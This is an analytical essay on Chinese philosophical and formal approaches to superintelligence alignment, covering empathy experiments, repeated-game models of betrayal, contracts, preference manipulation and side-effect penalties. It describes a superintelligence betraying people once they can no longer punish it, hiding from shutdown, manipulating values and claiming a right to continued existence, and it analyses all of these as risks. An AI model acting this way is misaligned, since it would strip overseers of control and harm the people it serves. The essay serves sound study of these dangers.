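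The case against relying on human feedback comes partly from Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Confucian who held that people have innate moral knowledge. He summed up his philosophy in four sentences, which Zeng gives in English. Wang wrote that the substance of the mind has neither good nor evil, that good and evil appear once intentions form, and that conscience is knowing good and evil. The fourth sentence is about doing good and getting rid of evil.

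Zeng and colleagues apply this to the way companies build language models. A model contains neither good nor evil before training, and training on human writing introduces both. Feedback from human raters is supposed to teach the model to know good from evil. Zeng and colleagues think this fails, because knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and only something with a self can think. In their view, present models merely process information, so the inner sequence has to start with a self.

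The first half of the diagnosis is apt, because people write cruel things as well as kind ones, and a model trained on their writing can produce both. The argument about the self is weaker. It relies on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", but Descartes used his thinking to prove that he existed, not to show that a builder must give a machine a sense of self before it can think.

Wang's philosophy also fits machines badly in one respect, because he thought people could recover a conscience they already had, whereas a model has none and its builders have to supply one. If a model can give every right answer without understanding any of them, the builders cannot tell from its answers whether they have succeeded. Wang's idea of the unity of knowledge and action, which Zeng also cites, is more useful here. It implies that someone who says lying is wrong and then lies does not really know that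 it is wrong. A tester could at least look for similar gaps between a model's statements and its behavior.

### Feeling another agent's distress

Zeng's colleagues have simulated two parts of the sequence. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a small network modelled on brain regions that process emotion. It has about 16,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

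Agent A first explores a grid. When it runs into danger, its "negative emotion" neurons fire and its colour changes from green to red, and the network learns to connect the two. Later, when A sees agent B turn red, A's own negative neurons fire. This lowers a signal modelled on dopamine, which A is trained to keep high. A can restore the signal by going to a square that makes B green again. But A also has its own target, worth 10 points, and loses a point for every step, so the detour to help B lowers A's score.

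The researchers could adjust the empathy by inhibiting some of the emotion neurons. With the neurons firing at 95 per cent, A helped in every episode once training had settled. At 70 per cent it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, and at 45 per cent in three to six. At 10 per cent it never helped.

A second test had three agents and ten snowdrifts. Whenever an agent cleared a drift, all three gained 6 points, but the one that cleared it lost 4. Empathic agents cleared about 8.5 drifts on average. Agents trained by a standard method, the deep Q-network (DQN), cleared 4.28, and a version that imagines itself in the other's place cleared 4.59. Agents that disliked unequal rewards cleared 6.2, and agents that shared their rewards cleared 6.71. The empathic agents were clearly more cooperative, but this was hardly self-sacrifice, because an agent still gained 2 points overall for each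 drift it cleared.

Strong empathy was easy to exploit. When B pretended to be in distress half the time, A made 63 pointless rescues along with 124 useful ones, and reached its own target in only 4 of 10 trials. When the researchers had A check B's surroundings for danger, the pointless rescues stopped and A reached its target in every trial. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the deception was crude and that better liars would be harder to catch.

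### Smashing the vat

The other experiment is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang breaks a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) put an agent in six small grids with vats, some of which held a trapped person. The agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.01 for each step. The grid itself gave no reward for saving anyone and no penalty for breaking vats.

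The researchers added two rewards that the agent calculated for itself:

R<sub>total</sub> = (R<sub>env</sub> − αR<sub>nse</sub> + βR<sub>emp</sub>) / ((α + β) / 2)

Here R<sub>env</sub> is the reward from the grid, R<sub>nse</sub> is a penalty for negative side effects and R<sub>emp</sub> is the empathy reward. The weights α and β set how much the last two count. To calculate the penalty and the empathy reward, the agent invents many random goals and learns from its own experience how well it could pursue each one from any position. It has been stuck in a vat, so it has learned that someone in a vat can achieve almost nothing. For the empathy reward, it imagines being in the other person's position and compares the results of acting and doing nothing. Breaking the vat scores well because it frees the person to do other things.

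With both additions, the agent rescued the person more than 99 per cent of the time in each of the four grids with a trapped person. In the two grids where the rescue required a detour, a DQN agent, which had only the grid's reward, rescued the person 0 and 3.5 per cent of the time. In a simple grid with nobody trapped, the agent with both additions left about 99 per cent of vats unbroken, compared with about 4 per cent for the DQN agent.

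In one grid, however, the DQN agent had no concern for people but rescued the person 98.7 per cent of the time, because it broke the vat that stood in its way. An agent with the penalty for side effects but no empathy rescued the person 0.3 per cent of the time, since it would not break the vat. Good results can thus come from indifference, and a machine that only avoids doing damage may leave a child to drown. This supports the point that a Daoist superintelligence would need care as well as restraint.

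### What small agents can show about a large one

Zeng and colleagues cite both experiments as early signs of moral intuition and reasoning. Tong and colleagues claim less, saying that their method does not depend on the agent understanding human morality and that their grids are too simple. By the standard that Zeng's group derives from Wang Yangming, the agent that breaks the vat does good without knowing what is good.

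The altruism is also less spontaneous than the papers suggest. Zhao and colleagues chose to amplify the empathy signal so that it would outweigh the agent's own task, on the principle that an agent should never be indifferent to distress. This choice is sensible, but the priority came from the designers, and the same network became selfish when they inhibited enough of its neurons. A superintelligence that could change its own design might make itself selfish in the same way.

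Relieving distress is also not quite the same as helping. Agent A acts to stop its own negative neurons from firing, and in the grid it can only do this by helping B. A superintelligence would have other ways, such as looking away or giving people something to calm them. People can also need help without being distressed. The villagers by the river may be cheerful because they don't believe the forecast, so a machine that responded only to visible distress would have no reason to warn them.

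The agent in the vat experiment avoids this difficulty because it considers what people can do. But it judges their situation from its own experience, because both live in the same environment. That works for two agents on a grid, where being stuck is bad for both. The marquis of Lu likewise assumed that what was good for him would be good for the seabird. A machine that counted options might conclude that the villagers would be better off in a city, where they could pursue more goals, even though they want to stay where they are.

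An experiment from outside Zeng's group supports one part of the theory. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) used simple agents that had to keep themselves fed. They shared food reliably only when the researchers linked their internal states, so that one agent's hunger affected the other. Perceiving a partner's need was not enough. This is a reason to treat empathy as a separate step after theory of mind. It is also a reason to doubt the 2023 forecast that altruism will increase with intelligence, since the sharing depended on a link the researchers had built.

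The experiments show that designers can make a simple agent help another and that the form of the empathy matters, but not that the help would continue if the agent became far more capable than the one it helps. No agent in these tests could redesign itself or hide its aims from the researchers, and the agents had little to gain from harming anyone. Researchers could run a more relevant test by giving a system the same concern early on, increasing its abilities in stages, and checking at each stage whether it still helped when it could gain more by neglecting others and believed nobody was watching.

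### Values that both sides may revise

Zeng and colleagues say they want a superintelligence that remains "fundamentally human-centric", with humility and respect for people. They want it to learn morality from human societies without adopting human bias and selfishness. But they see "no reasonable logic" by which a superintelligence should or would keep conventional human values, because it would be able and willing to improve on them. It would also ask for rights of its own, such as privacy, dignity and continued existence. People would therefore have to change their values too, and they and the superintelligence would together design the values of a symbiotic society.

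The two positions are compatible if some values are fixed and others can change. The machine might, for instance, be free to question our ideas about property but never our right to live. The paper, however, describes its principles as a very initial design, to be revised by generations of humans and machines, and does not exempt the machine's concern for people. If that concern can also be revised, the process meant to bring harmony could produce a superintelligence that is no longer human-centred.

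Someone would also have to decide which human values are biases. The villagers want to stay near the graveyard where their parents are buried, and they regard this as a duty. A superintelligence might treat it as an irrational attachment that they will grow out of. Li's mutual adjustment would require the machine to take their view seriously enough to change its plans, but "co-design" does not ensure this when the machine can out-argue everyone in the village.

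Zeng and colleagues insist that oversight and empathy be combined early, while AI is still controllable, but they think only AGI or superintelligence will be able to help design shared values. The most important negotiation, over those values, would therefore begin when people might no longer be able to reject its result. It would be safer to settle beforehand which protections are not negotiable, including people's right to refuse a proposed change.

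They admit that there would be "no guarantee" of harmony, though they think the machines would have good reasons to live in harmony with people if the two had designed their shared values together. The plan fails if either side fails. People could therefore do their whole share and still depend on the superintelligence choosing harmony, and they could only hope that its character would lead it to do so.

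### Putting safety first

By 2026 Zeng sounded more worried. In 2023 he and his co-authors had thought that superintelligence would probably be very altruistic. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) on 13 February, he hoped that it would be "superaltruistic" but asked what would happen if it were "super-malevolent". He wanted safety to come first, even if people worried that it would hold back a model's abilities, and said it was better to slow down than to risk an irreversible disaster.

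He still thought human feedback would probably not work on a superintelligence. He called it "an ideal vision" that such a machine would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, and said that risks could be minimised only if AI went from complying with ethics to having morality. So he had not given up his theory, but nobody yet knows how to achieve this ideal. Until someone does, builders who put safety first have to protect people with limits, testing and the international institution he asks for.

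Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai also expect humans and superintelligence to live together, but they rely more on agreements than on character. Their paper, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, proposes "intelligent contracts" between people and machines. A monitoring system would detect ethical friction as it arose and suspend the dispute, using a logic with four values instead of just true and false. People would then deliberate and decide. If the village council objected to the machine's plan for a levee, work would stop until people had settled the matter. These contracts give people the final decision, whereas Li's account of harmony leaves it unclear who decides.

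Yang and colleagues recognise that contracts between unequal parties are fragile. They criticise agreements that states make only out of necessity, because a state may withdraw once it is strong enough, and they want a "positive" contract that does not start from such need. But a superintelligence would be strong enough to withdraw from this contract too, so the contract would last only if the superintelligence chose to keep it or people could still enforce it. Both sides would also need to agree in advance on how to handle emergencies, because a rule that suspends every dispute favours whatever happens when nobody acts, such as a village flooding when a river rises.

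## What would keep a superintelligence to these ideals

Harmony and restraint have the same weakness as the contract that Yang and colleagues propose. If nobody can compel a superintelligence to follow these ideals, it needs its own reason to do so. Philosophers have looked for that reason in what it gains from people, what it fears and what it understands.

### A machine that needs people

Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two problems. A limited AI may do harm by taking an instruction literally, as the god did when he granted King Midas his golden touch, because it cannot grasp what people leave unsaid. A superintelligence would understand people but might follow purposes of its own. Xia calls this second problem "value symbiosis" and thinks that solving the first leads directly to it.

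Xia draws on a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett in which a robot has to fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the cart holding the battery, but the bomb is on the cart too. A better robot works out the consequences of its actions, and is still considering how the colour of the room might change when the bomb goes off. A third sorts relevant consequences from irrelevant ones and also runs out of time. Following Hubert Dreyfus, Xia argues that people avoid this problem because they have bodies with needs, so some things matter to them from the start. He would therefore give the machine a fragile body that it has to maintain. The machine would then develop its own values, which might be hostile to people. Language models now handle many such puzzles without a body, which weakens his case for giving machines one, but a machine could still acquire its own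 purposes in other ways.

Xia's first remedy is mutual benefit, in which each side flourishes only if the other does. When two species live off the same resources in the same way, one tends to die out, so he would have people and machines live in different places and do different work. Machines could prefer dusty deserts and leave the sunny fields to people. They could carry bricks and tighten screws while people write poetry and do philosophy. Each side should also supply something the other cannot make. The machines might process data, and people might generate the machines' electricity. Xia concludes that a superintelligence must not control the production of every resource or have more general abilities than people.

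A machine with narrower abilities than ours is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so requiring that limit avoids the problem. Making the machine depend on us for electricity is a better idea, but if it could design a power station, it would need ours only until it built one, and people would have to stop it from doing so. A dependent party also has a motive to end its dependence, as countries that import all their oil do. Some human contributions, such as consent, have no substitute, but these matter only to a machine that already cares what people decide.

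Mutual benefit also protects only the people who provide the benefit. Suppose the villagers by the river run a dam that powers the machine. If forty of them are enough to run it, mutual benefit gives the machine no reason to rescue the other three hundred.

### A society of several intelligences

Wang and Ma (2023), in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, think the future can take only two forms. Either each new kind of intelligence destroys and replaces the last in a zero-sum game, or several kinds live together in a harmonious society where all can gain. They hope for the second, whose members might include genetically enhanced humans, swarms of robots and even an intelligent planet.

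Wang and Ma concede that people would have no advantage over a superintelligence in a zero-sum contest, so their case depends on reaching a society that is not zero-sum. They appeal to evolution and game theory to show that this is possible, but they do not work through a game. The possibility of mutual gain is not enough, because one side may gain more by cheating. Evolution is no more reassuring, since it produced both the partnership of bees and flowers and the competition that worries Xia.

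In their practical advice, they instead call for laws, ethics committees like those in medicine, and an early effort to cultivate compassion in AI, which they think would probably prevent human extinction or enslavement. A compassionate machine would have a reason to spare people whether or not it gained from them.

They also want people to give up the view that AI must only obey, and to accept that AI can have moral standing. They borrow the philosopher John Searle's account of social status, in which something has a status because a community declares and accepts that it does, as with money. A self-aware AI could then declare its own moral standing. But on this account, human standing also depends on what a community accepts. Once superintelligences belonged to the community, or formed their own, they could stop accepting that humans have moral standing.

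### A game that repeats

Game theorists study such relations with a repeated game in which two parties choose in each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. Suppose the machine gets 3 points in every round in which both sides cooperate. If it betrays people, it gets 5 points in that round, but people never cooperate again and it gets 1 point in every later round.

How the machine chooses depends on how much it values the future. Let δ be the weight it gives to each round compared with the round before, so that at δ = 0.9 a point in the next round is worth nine-tenths of a point now. Endless cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − δ), and betrayal is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

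δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A machine that gives the next round at least half the weight of this one therefore has no reason to betray people, even if it cares nothing for them. But this result assumes that the machine's payoff after betrayal is 1. That payoff rises if people become less able to punish the machine, or if it learns to replace what they supplied. If the payoff is P, the required weight is (5 − 3)/(5 − P), which increases with P.

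| Machine's payoff in each round after a betrayal | Lowest weight on the future at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | No weight below 1 is enough |

If the machine scores 3 without people, it does as well as it would with them, so betraying them once gains it 2 extra points and loses it nothing afterwards. If it scores more than 3 without them, it would prefer to be rid of people, however patient it was.

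A superintelligence that expected to run for centuries might be extremely patient. It might give the next round a weight of 0.99 and keep cooperating even at a payoff of 2.9. This supports the argument from mutual benefit, but people would be safe only by a small margin, because one new power station could raise the payoff to 3.

The calculation also depends on people noticing a betrayal at once. If they take ten rounds to notice and the machine collects 5 in each, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.93, even if they can still cut its later payoff to 1. Late punishment deters much less, so Rost's worry that people cannot follow what a superintelligence is doing matters here too.

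Cooperation between a superintelligence and humans is possible, but not certain, if both give enough weight to the future. If each side expects the other to betray it, each does best by betraying first, and this mistrust is as stable as cooperation. The two sides would have to establish trust while humans still had something to withhold.

Suppose the machine cares a little about people. They also get 3 from each round of cooperation and nothing after a betrayal, and the machine counts each of their points as a fraction *c* of one of its own. Even when the machine's own payoff after betrayal is 3, the threshold becomes 1 − 1.5*c*. If *c* is 0.1, the machine cooperates whenever its weight on the future is at least 0.85. If *c* is two-thirds, it cooperates even if it ignores the future. A little care can therefore replace much human power, but the game leaves out where that care would come from.

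### A contract kept from fear of a successor

The Chinese writer Zhang Xiaoyu proposes a contract that a superintelligence would keep because it would fear a still stronger successor. It would be weak compared with that successor, as people are compared with it. If it wants the successor to spare the weak, it has a reason to spare them too. The idea is attractive because people would not have to enforce the contract.

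The repeated game can show how strong this fear would need to be. Suppose people have lost all power, so the machine would get 3 in every round after betraying them unless a successor appears. Each of those rounds carries a 1 per cent chance of a successor, which would take everything from a machine that betrayed people but leave alone one that cooperated. The machine then cooperates if its weight on the future is about 0.89 or more, so even a small chance of a successor in each round could deter a patient machine.

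The difficulty is the successor's motive. It would have to find out how its predecessor treated people and then act on what it found. If it does this out of concern for people, the contract depends on the kindness of a machine that does not exist yet. If it does this because it fears its own successor, the same question arises about that successor. The strongest machine of all would have nobody to fear and no need to honour the contract. If its predecessor could foresee this, it would have no reason to honour the contract either, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier machine, back to the first. The chain can hold only if no machine knows that it is the last. Even then, a chain in which each machine destroys its predecessor would be just as stable.

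Fear could also make the first machine more dangerous. The simplest way for it to escape a stronger successor is to stop anyone from building one, and people are the most likely builders. A frightened superintelligence might close our laboratories or do something worse. It would resemble Gou Jian, who served the stronger state of Wu until he could destroy it, except that it would be waiting until it was safe from its successors.

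An intelligent contract would not rely on this threat. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026), all parties could always renegotiate it "on an equal footing". If one side were far more capable, however, that right would mainly help that side, which could reopen any term it disliked.

### Recognition between bodies that can be hurt

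Xia does not think mutual benefit is enough either. People have fought religious wars with little to gain materially, and the philosopher Axel Honneth argues that many conflicts are struggles for recognition. Machines that developed in different surroundings would have different values, so they might quarrel with one another as well as with us. Xia therefore wants mutual recognition, in which people and machines value each other for their own sake, not only as tools. He prefers a politics that respects the differences between groups to one that treats everybody alike. This is close to the Confucian contrast between harmony and sameness.

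Recognition of this kind requires some shared experience. Xia explains that you can honour somebody as a poet only if you share a practice in which poetry matters. He would provide this common ground by giving the machine a body that can be hurt and an ability to feel with others.

His two remedies conflict. For mutual benefit, machines would live in the desert and people in the fields so that they do not compete, but living apart would leave them little of the shared world that recognition requires. The vulnerability that comes with a fragile body may also not last. A superintelligence that could copy itself would lose little when one body broke, so its sense of danger would no longer be like ours. As long as it was vulnerable, it would have good reason to fear people, who could damage it.

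The recognition could also be one-sided. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, Sun and Wang warn of "reverse value alignment", in which values flow from AI to people. They describe three stages: deception about values, the surrender of human sovereignty, and a kind of colonisation. If this happened to the villagers, they and the machine would both report perfect mutual recognition. Sun and Wang want a balance between two subjects, human and AI, but a superintelligence's much greater capability would itself upset that balance. Yi Zeng's claim that human conduct will shape how AI treats us has a related problem, because good treatment influences only a machine that is disposed to return it.

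Xia does not choose between alignment and symbiosis. He describes a spiral in which each solution brings a new risk, and says that even a successful symbiosis might end with people declining and dying out.

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang takes the opposite view, that trying to give machines selves and feelings is itself dangerous. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019), he argues that the threat comes from an AI's self-consciousness, not its capacity. An AI that could reflect on its own system would know how to rebuild it under new rules, and one that invented a language as powerful as ours could do anything it wanted. Zhao thinks AI would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and values, because he believes all hostility arises from these. Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, lists the safeguards Zhao proposed in another essay: enough energy that people and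 machines need not compete for it, a device that destroys any AI trying to alter its own programming, and a new world politics based on the old Chinese idea of "all-under-heaven" (*tianxia*). Zhao's argument applies most directly to Wang and Ma's plan to plant human consciousness in machines, since a mind that learns compassion from us could learn resentment in the same way. But he overstates it, because a machine without any human feeling could still flood the village out of indifference. In a comment published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Zhao writes that all response strategies "have their shortcomings and may prove ineffective".

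### Wisdom that comes with intelligence

Some people expect a superintelligence to have "superwisdom", meaning that it would treat us well simply because it is so intelligent. They argue that telling better from worse is part of intelligence, and that some things are better regardless of what anyone thinks. Hexagonal cells, for example, divide a honeycomb into equal parts with the least possible wall. They think a machine that kept improving itself would get better at seeing such excellence, so it would recognise what is valuable in human beings and preserve us.

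The weak step in the argument is from recognising value to caring about it. A machine could prove that hexagonal cells use the least wax and still have no interest in making honeycombs. To improve itself, a machine has to judge which changes would help it reach its goals, but not whether those goals are good. More generally, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might understand exactly why the villagers love their graveyard and use that knowledge only to persuade them to leave.

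Wang Yangming's doctrine of the unity of knowledge and action implies that a machine that really knew what was right would do it. But moral knowledge in this sense is more than the ability to solve problems, so anyone relying on the doctrine to keep a superintelligence to these ideals has to show that greater intelligence brings such knowledge.

A superintelligence that recognized that humanity is valuable and acted on this might still not protect most people. Bo Le, the horse trainer in the *Zhuangzi*, could recognize a good horse, but his training killed more than half of his horses. A machine that valued our species for its rarity or complexity could preserve it by keeping a few thousand people in a reserve. It might also find something it valued more.

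The orthogonality thesis claims only that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible, not that one is likely. A machine that learns from human writing may pick up human concerns along with human knowledge, so in practice more capable systems may also be more decent. But that decency would come from the training, so builders would have to check whether the training had worked.

Self-revision poses a further problem for believers in superwisdom, who need the machine to be able to examine its goals and discard bad ones. A machine with this freedom could also examine its concern for people, find that this concern was an accident of training, and discard it. People sometimes do the same when they learn where one of their drives comes from and decide that its origin gives them no reason to obey it.

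Some people who believe that wisdom would make a superintelligence treat humans well conclude that attempts to control AI only delay the good outcome or spoil it. Abandoning control for this reason would be a bad bet. If the belief is right, limits on a superintelligence would cause some delay, but if it is wrong, people who abandoned control would have given up the power on which the argument from mutual benefit depends.

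### Where people need power and where the machine needs to care

In the repeated game, a machine that does not care about people cooperates only as long as betraying them would leave it worse off later. The arguments from mutual benefit and from a positive-sum society therefore hold only if people keep some power. People must control a resource the machine needs and cannot soon replace, and they must be able to notice a betrayal in time to withhold that resource. Zhang's contract also relies on power, but that power belongs to a successor, and people can neither hold nor direct it. Recognition and compassion do not require people to have power, but they assume a machine that already cares about people. Superwisdom assumes this too, unless its defenders can show that intelligence alone produces such care.

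Control over the machine's electricity and the machine's own kindness each reduce how much people need of the other. If the machine's payoff after betrayal is 2.5 and it does not care about people at all, it must give the future a weight of at least 0.8 to keep cooperating. If it values people's payoff at a tenth of its own, 0.68 is enough. People therefore have reason to keep control of the electricity even if the machine seems kind, and to work on its kindness even while they have that control.

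The order in which people do this matters. While they can still reduce the machine's payoff to 1, any reasonably patient machine will cooperate, whether or not it cares about them. The villagers could therefore live happily beside it for years without learning whether it cares. They would find out when it no longer needed their dam, and by then they could not change the machine.

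## Writing harmony and restraint as objectives for a machine

Builders often train a machine by giving it an objective, a formula that scores outcomes, and adjusting the machine until it scores well. The formulas closest to harmony and restraint come from mainstream AI research, and nobody designed them as Confucian or Daoist. Comparing them with the ideals is still useful, because whoever writes a formula has to settle questions that Yan Ying and the *Daodejing* could leave to a reader's judgement. The examples here use the village by the river, with invented scores.

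### Three villagers and one taste

Suppose one villager fishes, another farms and a third keeps a shop, and they rate their lives 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. A builder who takes harmony to mean that everybody is content might tell the machine to raise the average rating. The machine could do this by improving the nets, the soil and the shop's supplies. If it were persuasive enough, it could instead change the villagers' tastes until all three wanted the same shopkeeper's life, which it could easily provide. Each would then rate their life 10. The machine would choose this outcome because it earns a perfect score, but Yan Ying would call it sameness rather than harmony.

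Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man who does not want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original tastes, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives every further exposure +100. An AI that plans more than two steps ahead therefore scores highest by converting him. They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that an AI that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change people's tastes if the change would leave them more satisfied on average than they could otherwise be.

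In the village, the machine need not plan very far ahead to favor reshaping. Suppose the change takes one miserable year in which everybody rates life at 1. Over *T* years, the villagers' mean satisfaction adds up to 7*T* if the machine leaves them alone and 1 + 10(*T* − 1) if it reshapes them. Reshaping gives the higher total whenever *T* is more than 3, and over the ten years before the flood the totals are 91 and 70. Builders could make the machine plan for shorter periods, but this creates other problems. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system that considers only the next click will serve clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

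*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that measuring success by expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets its way by shaping what they want. Some researchers argue that some existing recommender systems already have this kind of objective, since these systems judge each click by the tastes the user has at that moment.

### Holding people to their present values

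An obvious fix is to score every future by the values people have now. The three villagers would rate the shopkeeper's life at 2, 3 and 10 by their present values. The mean is 5, less than 7, so the machine doesn't change their tastes.

The mean still allows the machine to sacrifice somebody. A plan that the villagers rate at 10, 10 and 2 has a mean of 7.33 and scores higher than their present lives, although it ruins the third villager's life. Metz's objection to maximising harmony applies here, and a builder would have to add a minimum rating for each person.

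Fixing present values also rules out changes that most people would welcome. Suppose the villagers could try living in raised houses around a shared boatyard. They would rate that life 6, 6 and 7 today, but 9, 8 and 9 after two years of living it. The machine would not even propose a trial, because the mean by present values is only 6.33. Li's condition of mutual adjustment requires the parties to change one another, but this objective gives the machine no credit for any change in what people value.

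People with bad or mistaken values would be stuck with them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user named Charlie, who currently approves of his own unhealthy thinking. The chatbot would encourage that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the builders recorded his values, the AI would keep him one. The rule also doesn't reliably stop a machine from changing people. Another of their characters, Derek, wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI loyal to his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

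Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when everybody has an assistant that remembers their past values. In their model, people's values move towards those that suit current conditions at a rate *w*, while the assistant pulls them back towards its record of them with strength *α*. The assistant updates this record at a rate *λ*. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, people's values end up behind by

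lag = *v*(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*)

With the researchers' standard settings, *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the lag is 20*v* without pull from the assistant and 40*v* with a pull of *α* = 0.1. An assistant that updated five times as fast would cut the 40*v* lag to 24*v*. In a simulation of a sudden, extreme change, people with weak assistants recovered quickly. People with strong assistants stayed badly adapted and kept using them because person and assistant still agreed.

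The model assumes one set of values suits current conditions best and counts any distance from that set as a loss. The villagers might reply that they are right to keep tending their parents' graves even if other values would suit current conditions better. Tomašev and colleagues concede that resisting social change can be a moral duty. In their simulations, values shared by the whole society also pulled people away from the values that suited their own community, which gives the villagers some reason to worry about sameness.

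### Deciding which changes count

A compromise would give some weight to the values people have now and some to those they will have later. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes something similar for a person choosing between possible futures. If *p* is the share of the weight given to present values, the shopkeeper's life scores 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*), and leaving the villagers alone scores 7. Reshaping therefore scores higher whenever *p* is less than 0.6. The result depends on *p*, and a builder cannot derive the right value of *p* from the formula.

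The formula also leaves out how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes of moral preference, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and concludes that builders need to understand the mechanism behind a change. A villager who likes the raised house after living in one has changed differently from a villager whom the machine has worn down. The objective would need a record of the machine's influence as well as a rating, so that someone could check whether the villagers would still approve if they knew the cause, but the machine would be best placed to falsify that record.

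Carroll and colleagues also consider judging an AI's conduct by the values people would have developed if it had done nothing. Of their eight objectives, this is the closest to the Daoist idea of the self-so. Under it, people lose any improvement the machine could have helped them make, and the machine can still influence them harmfully. A stricter version forbids the machine to change how people's values develop at all, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy this permits is inaction.

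The last proposal allows influence only if every version of the person, before and after, considers it at least as good as inaction. A plain warning about the flood might pass, since nearly anyone would rather know. Reshaping the villagers fails, and so does the trial of raised houses, because their present selves rate it below inaction. A builder who tried to write harmony as an objective this way would get a machine that mostly leaves people alone.

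### Charging the machine for its side effects

Researchers have written formulas for leaving things alone more directly, by making a machine pay for its side effects. The best-known method is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*. The machine has a main task and a set of extra goals that it never has to pursue. Before acting, it estimates how well it could achieve each extra goal after the action and how well it could achieve the same goal after doing nothing. Its reward is then

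R<sub>AUP</sub> = R − λ × (Σ |Q<sub>i</sub>(act) − Q<sub>i</sub>(do nothing)|) / scale

R is the reward for the task, and Q<sub>i</sub> is how well the machine could achieve extra goal *i*. The scale keeps the penalty in proportion, and the weight λ (a different quantity from the assistant's updating rate) sets how heavily side effects are penalized. A robot that breaks a vase loses points on every extra goal that involves the vase, so its designers don't need to write a separate rule about vases.

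For the village, we can simplify this to benefit minus a weight times the change in what people can attain, compared with doing nothing. Forced relocation has a benefit of 10 because it protects everybody, but it changes what people can attain by 4. Warning the villagers and offering help has a benefit of 7, because some will refuse, and changes what people can attain by 0.5.

| Action | Benefit | Change | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 3 | Score at weight 20 |
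|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced relocation | 10 | 4 | **8** | −2 | −70 |
| Warning with an offer | 7 | 0.5 | 6.75 | **5.5** | −3 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

At a weight of 0.5 the machine moves people by force, at 3 it warns them and offers help, and at 20 it does nothing. It chooses to warn and offer help at any weight between about 0.86 and 14. That range is wide, but a builder who did not know the benefits and changes in advance could still choose a weight outside it. The grid experiments in *Conservative Agency* had a similar limit, since the agent never finished its task when the weight was above 1.

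In those experiments, Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random, and surprisingly, five were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner nobody could get it out of. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later used a single random goal in larger simulated worlds, and their agent still avoided many side effects. Random goals work because very different goals often depend on the same things, so a machine can show some restraint without a list of human values.

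But the original formula measures what the machine itself can achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that the main penalties for side effects are all defined from the agent's perspective. A superintelligence might be able to achieve exactly as much after clearing the village as before, in which case it would receive no penalty. Measuring what people can attain, as the table does, avoids this problem, but the machine then needs a good model of what people can do.

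### What the machine compares its actions with

The penalty also depends on the baseline, the state of the world with which the machine compares its effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as damage, so the robot takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. A machine with this baseline might try to keep the villagers as they were when it started.

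The baseline could instead be what would have happened if the machine had never acted. Then a robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase breaks in the baseline. In the village, the machine could pull a man from the river, collect its reward and drop him in again. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the machine is penalised for a rescue only once and gains nothing by undoing it. The comparison also has to include later effects, since a drainage channel that the machine blocks in summer harms nobody until the river rises.

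### Why the boats stay tied up

On the night of the flood, sending the boats has a benefit of 8. It also raises what people can attain by 6, because it saves people who would otherwise drown. With a penalty weight of 3 on that change, the rescue scores 8 − 3 × 6 = −10. Doing nothing scores 0, so the machine doesn't send the boats.

Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses in what a machine can achieve. Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalise gains. If people are about to switch a machine off, hiding from them increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the penalty on all changes, partly to remove incentives to preserve particular capabilities.

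In this example a weight of 1 would have worked, since the warning scores 6.5 against 6 for force, and the rescue scores 2. But only weights between about 0.86 and 1.33 give the right answer in both cases, and with a slightly different flood there could be no weight that does.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues developed, penalises a machine only for making possible states of the world harder to reach. Under this measure, the rescue incurs no penalty and scores 8. Each state is assessed separately, so gains elsewhere do not cancel a loss. A machine that moved the villagers to a city full of opportunities would still lose points for taking away the river.

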